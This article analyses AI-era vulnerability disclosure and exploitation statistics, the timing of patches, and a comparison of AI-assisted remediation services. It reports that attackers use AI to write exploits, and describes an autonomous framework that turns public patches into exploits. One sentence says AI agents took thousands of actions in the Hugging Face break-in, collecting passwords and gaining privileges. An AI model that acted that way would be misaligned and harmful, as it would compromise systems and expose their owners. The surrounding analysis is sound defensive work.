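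Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. It based this mainly on how the script looked. The script was full of explanatory notes like those in a programming textbook, and it had detailed help menus, very tidy formatting and a made-up severity score.

These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that a model found the flaw. A criminal has little reason to invent a severity score, so a model probably wrote the script. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's argument that a model found the flaw depends on the type of flaw. The tool's developers had built a fixed exception into the login rules, and it contradicted the second check. Fuzzers and static analysis tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, while an AI model can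 compare what the code does with what its developers seem to have intended. An experienced human researcher can do the same, so this part of the case is suggestive at best.

The exploit was also less dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker needed a valid username and password to use it. Google saw more ambitious work by groups linked to governments. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

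### More flaws, and more attacks on them

Google's next large study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), also found that public flaws were the main problem. It came out on September 30 and covers January to August. It counted the flaws that became public each month and those that attackers were known to have exploited, and compared the flaws found by AI with the rest.

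Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which raises the monthly average by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably based on a different comparison, such as with the same eight months of 2025. The 141 exploited flaws are less than 1% of those disclosed, since July and August alone brought more than 20,000 disclosures.

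It is hard to tell how much of the doubling is due to AI. Many of the disclosures came from a few suppliers, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. The numbers were also rising long before Claude Mythos Preview. According to figures Greig cites from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, CVE submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, before Glasswing started, they were a third higher than a year earlier.

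Google also found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). According to Greig, AI agents mostly find medium- or high-risk flaws. Google rates a flaw as high risk if an attacker could do notable damage without first overcoming major defences. It expects exploits for such flaws to work reliably, and usually on a wide scale.

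Comparisons like these depend on accurate information about who found what, and people don't have to disclose that they used AI. Those who do may be more inclined to publicise a serious find than a trivial one. Researchers may also aim their agents at software where serious flaws are worth the most.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined Garrity's list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted discoveries from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in the first half of 2026. They had exploited one of the 126 Glasswing findings that had a published CVE.

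CyberScoop (2026) read too much into this when it concluded that fears of AI-discovered flaws fuelling more attacks were unfounded so far. Criminals who find flaws with AI don't report them to Berkeley, so the list consists almost entirely of flaws that researchers found and reported. Attackers may also exploit some of these flaws later, as Garrity acknowledges.

In VulnCheck's wider and more useful count, exploitation is growing much more slowly than discovery. VulnCheck learned of 495 flaws that attackers had begun to exploit in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. The 495 can't be compared directly with Google's 141, because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using. A third of VulnCheck's total were also in content management systems, the software behind many websites, with WordPress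 plugins making up a large part.

Google's example of how the two connect is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI found the flaw without human help. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. Between them, the groups stole data and installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on victims' machines.

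Google thinks this pattern explains the rise in exploitation better than a flood of new zero-days does. Attackers seem to find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws. This supports the premise of the launches in one important respect, because when attackers exploit a flaw that already has a patch, the victims are the organisations that haven't installed it.

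### "A week before the patch"

In October, Rudra repeated a claim from Red Hat and IBM that attacks on known vulnerabilities begin, on average, a week before any patch exists.

The figure almost certainly comes from Mandiant's annual report on the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated the mean time to exploit at −7 days for 2025. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By July, Mandiant's *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) was describing flaws as "often exploited a week before a patch even exists". A mean of −7 days doesn't show that this happens often. The later version about "known vulnerabilities" is even less justified, since many flaws that attackers use before a patch exists are unknown to the supplier.

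The data is from 2025, before any of the launches, so it can't show how the new models affected the speed of attacks. Kutscher blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on basic human and systemic failures, and did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

An average can also hide most of what a defender needs to know. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They attack three of them 60 days before a patch is available and the other seven 14 days after. The mean is:

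(3 × −60 + 7 × 14) ÷ 10 = −82 ÷ 10 = −8.2 days

The median, or middle value, for the ten flaws is a first attack 14 days after the patch. This describes the usual case much better than the average, which puts the attack more than a week before the patch. A bank that installs every patch within 13 days is ahead of the first attack on seven of the ten flaws, and a bank that takes a month is ahead on none.

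The real split in Google's data may be less favourable than this. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and the September study gives 127 exploited flaws for the same year. If the two counts cover the same flaws, attackers exploited about seven in ten before a patch was available, the reverse of the example. VulnCheck's broader list is more favourable. In 2025, 28.93% of its flaws had been exploited on or before the day their CVE was published, and this fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026.

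Patching quickly is worthwhile even after the first attack, because more victims usually follow. Help Net Security describes flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that at least two groups exploited before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025. Three more groups began exploiting them afterwards.

The published measures of attackers' speed differ partly because they start and stop the clock at different points.

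| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, mean | Patch available | First known attack | −1 day | −7 days (estimate) | no figure |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE published | First evidence of exploitation | no figure | 120 days | 80 days |
| Rapid7, median | Flaw published | CISA lists it as exploited | 8.5 days | 5.0 days | no figure |
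| Rapid7, mean | Flaw published | CISA lists it as exploited | 61.0 days | 28.5 days | no figure |

In Rapid7's (2026) figures for 2025, half of the flaws reached CISA's list within 5 days, but a few took so long that the mean was 28.5 days. The mean therefore makes attackers look slower than they usually are. VulnCheck's median is far longer because its list is much bigger and includes many old flaws.

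VulnCheck and Rapid7 both found attackers getting faster. But for 304 (61%) of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than a month after publication. For about 200, it appeared within 31 days, much the same number as in 2024 and 2025, even though far more flaws were being published. A company that reliably patched within a month would therefore have been ahead of most of the attacks VulnCheck knows about. This is a rough estimate, since a patch may come out before or after the CVE, and an attack may begin well before anyone notices it.

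All these measures exclude the flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority, and they track only how quickly attackers act. Testing whether people patch too slowly would also require measuring how long companies take to install fixes. The most detailed public counts, which cover Anthropic's Glasswing findings, show the patches that maintainers have released but not whether companies have installed them.

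If the claim about the missing week were true of most flaws, it would be a good argument for finding flaws before attackers do, taking unnecessary systems off the internet, as Google advises, or blocking attacks at the network, as Palo Alto Networks offers to do. It would be a poor argument for buying faster patches, because no one can install a patch that doesn't exist. Patching also prevents only some intrusions. Exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Attackers got into many of the rest by other means, such as tricking staff over the phone, which accounted for 11%.

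### Turning patches into exploits

The strongest evidence for the premise came on November 16, when *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google had found attackers using an AI framework that turned security patches into exploits with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack of this kind on real targets.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) outlines how the framework worked. Each time the developers of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the old code with the new, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google found the framework and data stolen from victims on a server that the operator had left exposed. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear how many of the exploits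 worked, but the stolen data suggests that the operation was more than an experiment. For now, Google thinks that autonomous tools like this are easier to detect because they leave so many traces.

A person with the right skills could always do this comparison, as OpenSSF's disclosure guide warned maintainers, but it now takes less time and skill. In late August attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printing, before a fix was available. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign reached hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers had used AI to build their exploits. In one case they gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes of getting in.

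This makes it riskier to give fixes to some users before others. But for members of a service like Lightwell, the discovery strengthens the case for early access. A framework that watches public announcements can't detect an embargoed fix while members are installing it, so they are safer than if everyone had received the fix at once.

For everyone else, the discovery makes a leaked fix more dangerous, because anyone who gets one could have an exploit within a day. A leaked backport may be especially revealing because it contains only the security fix, while in a normal release an attacker has to find the few important lines among all the other changes.

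The end of the embargo is dangerous too, even without a leak. If Red Hat publishes a flaw and its patch before the upstream project has a release ready, automated attackers can start that day, while a hospital that relies on the free version has to wait for volunteers to release the fix. For outsiders, this delay between publication and an installable release therefore matters most. It disappears when Red Hat and the maintainers publish together, but outsiders still start patching later than members.

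### When the patch causes the failure

Faster patching also has drawbacks, which were publicly debated in November. On November 11 an outage at Microsoft disrupted email, Teams and other workplace tools around the world. Within about a week, systems also failed at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications fault grounded aircraft for hours.

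*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) traced the outages to what appeared to be routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

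The reporters did see an indirect connection with AI. Companies and public bodies are rushing to patch the flaws that AI tools find, and rushed patching can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. That is only one of several outages, and a cluster in a single month is not enough to show that such failures have become more common.

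The risk is easy to underestimate because each patch is unlikely to cause trouble. OpenAI had to undo 0.53% of the fixes from its own security sprint. At that rate, a bank that installed 600 fixes would have to undo about three. If one of those stopped the overnight payment run, it could cost the bank more than most of the 600 flaws would have, since attackers exploit only about one flaw in a hundred.

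It is therefore sensible to patch a few flaws very quickly and take the time to test the patches for the rest. According to VulnCheck, CISA's latest directive on security updates recommends ranking flaws by risk and fixing the most urgent within as little as three days. The signs of urgency include evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, an attack they could automate, and a system exposed to the public.

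Those criteria will be harder to apply if frameworks like the one Google found become common. A web application flaw with no known attacks when its patch comes out may have an automated exploit later the same day, so a team that waits for evidence of exploitation could be too late.

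## The approaches compared on the same three flaws

Take a bank that runs a Java payment program on Amazon's cloud. A security review finds three flaws:

- Library flaw: the bank has pinned a text library at version 5.3.17, which crashes on a badly formed payment reference. The maintainers fixed this in version 6.2, but upgrading would force the bank to rewrite and retest much of its program.
- Refund flaw: the bank's own code sends a refund to any account named in the request, without checking that the original payment came from there.
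- Permission flaw: the job that writes the nightly sales report needs one folder of files, but its cloud account can read every customer's records.

### The library flaw

Lightwell was built for this kind of flaw. If Red Hat covers the library, its engineers and AI models adapt the maintainers' fix to version 5.3.17, and its reviewers check the result. The bank then changes the version in its build file, tests the payment program and deploys it. Red Hat's support terms exclude help with applying patches, but IBM lists 14 consulting businesses, including its own and Red Hat's, that will connect customers to Lightwell and sort out their library versions.

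A Network member may still not get a fix, because Red Hat chooses which flaws to fix. The bank would need the more expensive Clearinghouse Premier to request a particular one.

Google's platform gives the bank two options. One is to download the source of 5.3.17, have CodeMender patch it and build the library itself. This is possible because CodeMender works on whatever source code the customer copies into its workspace, according to Google Cloud, and Gerstenhaber and Viernickel say it can analyse open-source and third-party software. The bank's developers would have to check a patch to code they didn't write, maintain the altered copy and adapt each later fix to it. Google's documentation covers writing and testing a patch but describes no service for maintaining the copy afterwards.

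The other option is to upgrade to 6.2 with AI doing much of the rewriting. deSouza promises that the platform will analyse library dependencies and help developers coordinate the changes. The bank would then have no altered copy, but it would still have to retest the whole program. Google hasn't published how often such upgrades succeed. If they become cheap and reliable, fewer companies will need backports, and Lightwell will be harder to sell.

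A bank with access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted models could use one to write the backport, and would end up with the same altered copy. The models' ability to find unknown flaws doesn't help here, because the maintainers have already announced this one.

A shared fund would have helped earlier. Alpha-Omega might have paid for the audit that found the flaw, or Akrites' engineers might have helped the maintainers write and check the fix in 6.2. The bank gets that fix free, but only if it upgrades.

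### The refund flaw

Only the bank has this code, so neither Lightwell nor a shared fund can repair it. CodeMender can look for the flaw, try to exploit it on a test build, and write a patch for one of the bank's developers to approve.

A missing business rule is harder to spot than a crash, because the program runs normally and the refund arrives. The agent can recognise the flaw only if it knows that refunds should go back to the account that paid. Customers can give CodeMender this sort of context, and the bank would be wise to do so. There is also little independent evidence on how well any agent repairs such flaws. PatchBench, the best test of AI-written patches so far, used only C and C++ flaws that made programs crash.

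OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Claude Security would do much the same job as CodeMender. Customers who use these scanning products also get proposed patches, whereas in April Glasswing mainly gave its members a powerful model and left the repairs to them. With all three products, the bank still has to review the patch, test it and put it into the live system.

The public record doesn't show which company's tool handles private code best. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source findings and omits what partners quietly fix in their own software. To find out, the bank could run each tool on an old version of its program with known flaws and compare the patches.

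The bank must also find out whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, no matter who writes the patch. An AI agent can search the logs for refunds that went to a different account, but someone who knows the business has to decide which were legitimate.

### The permission flaw

This flaw may not involve any faulty code. The fix is to remove access that the report job doesn't need. In Google's platform, Wiz handles this, and CodeMender doesn't need to write a patch.

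Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent* describes how the agent traces a problem through cloud resources, access policies, network paths and code changes to find its cause. The agent then recommends fixing or ignoring the problem, gives a confidence score, and writes out the steps, including the exact commands. One of Wiz's examples is very close to the bank's case. When a critical problem affects an Amazon server with access to sensitive data, the system sends the Green Agent's analysis to a developer. If the developer approves, the system removes the excessive permissions. Otherwise, it opens a ticket for someone to investigate. The feature that carries out the change was still in public preview when Wiz described it.

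The main danger is removing too much. Suppose the report job reads a second folder only at the end of each quarter. If the developer approves a change based on the past month's activity, the report will fail weeks later, when people may have forgotten the change. Wiz lets customers reverse these actions, and the Green Agent labels steps that might interrupt a service as suggested or optional. The bank still has to ask the report's users what the report needs.

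Many companies define their cloud settings in files and rebuild their systems from those files. If the bank corrects the permission only in the live account, the next rebuild may restore the old one. The Green Agent can propose a change to the file as well.

Wiz designed the agent to learn from a company's past decisions, so if staff have repeatedly ignored similar problems for the same reason, its advice will reflect that. This should reduce pointless alerts, but if those decisions were wrong, the agent could recommend repeating them.

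Lightwell's subscription does nothing about permissions. According to IBM's product page, the company sells separate consulting that looks for misconfigurations and gaps in access controls, which the bank could buy under another contract. A restricted model from Anthropic or OpenAI could probably spot the problem if the bank gave it the settings files, and could help an authorised tester demonstrate an attack. The bank would have to correct the permissions itself. A shared fund has no role, because the mistake exists only in this bank's account.

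The bank should probably repair this flaw first. The repair may take only an afternoon, and it limits the harm an intruder can do after getting in some other way. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions over four days, collecting passwords and keys and gaining wider privileges, according to Wiz.

### The four approaches side by side

| | Google AI Threat Defense | Lightwell | Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes | Akrites and Alpha-Omega |
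|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose code | The customer's code and cloud settings; libraries if the customer supplies the source | Listed Java and Python libraries, including old versions | The customer's code; some open-source projects | Open-source projects, mainly current versions |
| Stage of work | Finding, ranking, fixing, monitoring | Fixing and distribution; Premier also takes reports | Finding, confirming, drafting patches | Audits, sorting reports, fixing upstream |
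| Models | Gemini so far in CodeMender | Frontier and open models | Each company's own | Akrites prefers open-weight models |
| Human checks | The customer's developers | Red Hat's reviewers, then the customer's testers | The customer's staff; outside experts for some open-source findings | Akrites' engineers, then maintainers |
| Who gets the fix first | The customer | Usually Premier members, then Network members, then the public | The code's owner or maintainer | Mostly everyone at once; unclear for critical infrastructure |
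| Payment | CodeMender by tokens; the platform through Google's sales staff | Annual subscription | Usage charges, with credits or subsidies for some | Members' fees, lent engineers and donations |
| Published evidence | 72 open-source fixes in 2025, benchmark scores, customer quotes | More than 8,000 packages and 400 repaired flaws | 629 upstream patches for Anthropic, 458 accepted patches for OpenAI | More than 70 grants; no 2026 total of flaws fixed |

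The numbers in the last row count different things, so they can't be used to rank the four approaches. Lightwell's numbers are the hardest to check because the companies gave no library names or CVE numbers for the 400 flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *Java library vulnerabilities*).

### What they have in common

In all four approaches, AI models write or help write fixes and people approve them, but those people know different things. The bank's developer knows the payment program but may never have read the text library. Red Hat's reviewer knows how to backport a fix but has never seen the payment program, and a maintainer knows the library but not how the bank uses it. No subscription can replace the bank's own testing, because it is the only check that covers the library and the program together.

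Approval also takes time. At half an hour each, 600 patches would take a developer 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. Companies will be tempted to let more patches through without human review, and some sellers encourage this. In a post for Red Hat, Hellekson tells customers that Lightwell hasn't solved their problem if they can't deploy its patches safely "without manual intervention". He recommends automatic tests and a way to reverse a bad update. Automatic deployment is reasonable for a small change to a well-tested program, but for the bank it would make Red Hat's reviewers the last people to look at a patch before it reaches live payments.

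The approaches also depend on a few model suppliers. When Anthropic had to shut off two models in June, customers who used them directly lost access within hours. A Lightwell customer is better protected, since a finished patch keeps working whatever happens to the model that helped write it, and Red Hat uses more than one model. Organisations that look independent may still miss the same flaws if they rely on the same models. Many members of Chainguard's Athena coalition, for example, also take part in Glasswing or Daybreak, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

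Most of the figures come from organisations with something to sell, including supporters of the free route. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of Akrites, Varun Badhwar of the security company Endor Labs said that projects had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months. He didn't name a source, but the figure resembles Anthropic's May count, in which maintainers had patched 75 of 1,587 confirmed flaws, or 4.7%. If he was using that count, his figure makes maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had not yet told them about many of those flaws.

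### Where they get in each other's way

The approaches conflict most over who gets a library fix first. Red Hat gives fixes to Lightwell's members before the upstream project, while Akrites aims to fix the upstream library for everyone. Techstrong TV's *Red Hat Lightwell Targets the AI Vulnerability Patch Crisis* reports Red Hat's estimate that companies share 80–85% of the same software patterns, so one fix may help hundreds of them. This is a good reason to share fixes, but it supports a free upstream release at least as well as it supports a subscription.

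IBM and Red Hat also belong to Akrites. Suppose the bank reports a new library flaw to Lightwell and a hospital reports the same flaw to Akrites. If Akrites publishes a fix first, Lightwell's paying customers lose their head start, but if it waits for them to finish patching, the hospital stays exposed. Neither organisation appears to have published a rule for this situation.

Long embargoes may not hold. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the official disclosure. He calls for faster patches and releases. If he is right about the agents, members-first periods need to be short.

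Some maintainers also fear losing control of their projects. On a security mailing list in July, Eli Schwartz passed on a rumour that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" whenever a project was too slow. Wheeler (2026), in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied by citing the announcement's promise that fixes will flow back to the original projects. Akrites says it plans to take over releases only where a critical library has no maintainer. The rumour could still prove partly true, because someone has to decide whether a library still has a maintainer when its volunteer hasn't answered for two months.

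Google's and Red Hat's products can also conflict at the bank. If the bank patches 5.3.17 with CodeMender and later subscribes to Lightwell, Red Hat's build won't contain the bank's own changes, so the bank must drop one version or merge the two. If the bank's scanner misreads Red Hat's version suffix, the Green Agent could propose fixing a library that Red Hat has already repaired. IBM's July list of Lightwell technology partners includes Amazon and Microsoft but not Google, so a customer should test this combination before relying on it.

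### When to buy both, one or neither

Both products make sense for a large bank with hundreds of pinned libraries, a lot of its own code and a complicated cloud. Wiz can show which programs attackers could reach, and the bank can install Lightwell's patches on those first. Accenture and Deloitte are partners for both products, so the bank could hire either firm to connect the two.

Whether Lightwell is worth the money depends on how many backports a company needs. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, or about $3,000 a week, and one backport takes two weeks to write, check and maintain, each backport costs $6,000. The Network's price of nearly $1 million would pay for about 165 of them, or about 550 if CodeMender cut the work to three days. A company that needs only 20 backports a year would do better to write them itself if its developers are good enough, while one that needs a thousand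 should consider subscribing if Red Hat covers its libraries.

A company that keeps its libraries up to date but writes a lot of software has little use for Lightwell and should compare Google's platform with Daybreak and Claude Security. A company that runs old, rarely changed Java programs on its own machines might want Lightwell's patches and have little need for Google's cloud tools.

Slow deployment weakens the case for either product. Hellekson warns that a certified fix within 24 hours is little help to an organisation that takes six to nine months to install it. Suppose Lightwell delivers a fix after 1 day and an equally good free one arrives after 30. A company that needs 180 days to deploy either fix would cut its total exposure from 210 days to 181, or 14%. One that deploys in 14 days would cut it from 44 to 15, or 66%. At the median patching time of 47 days in Verizon's 2026 report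 on data breaches, which Wiz cites, the reduction would be 38%. Hellekson advises companies that need more than a couple of weeks to deploy a fix to improve their process. He also recommends starting with Lightwell Network and hiring Red Hat's consultants, but a slow company could spend the money on automatic tests first.

Many smaller organisations need neither. A regional hospital that buys nearly all its software has to rely on its suppliers to patch most of it. It would gain more from installing their updates promptly, closing unnecessary access and asking each supplier how quickly it patches the libraries in its products. For the few programs it wrote itself, the hospital could try a publicly available model or apply for one of the subsidised schemes.
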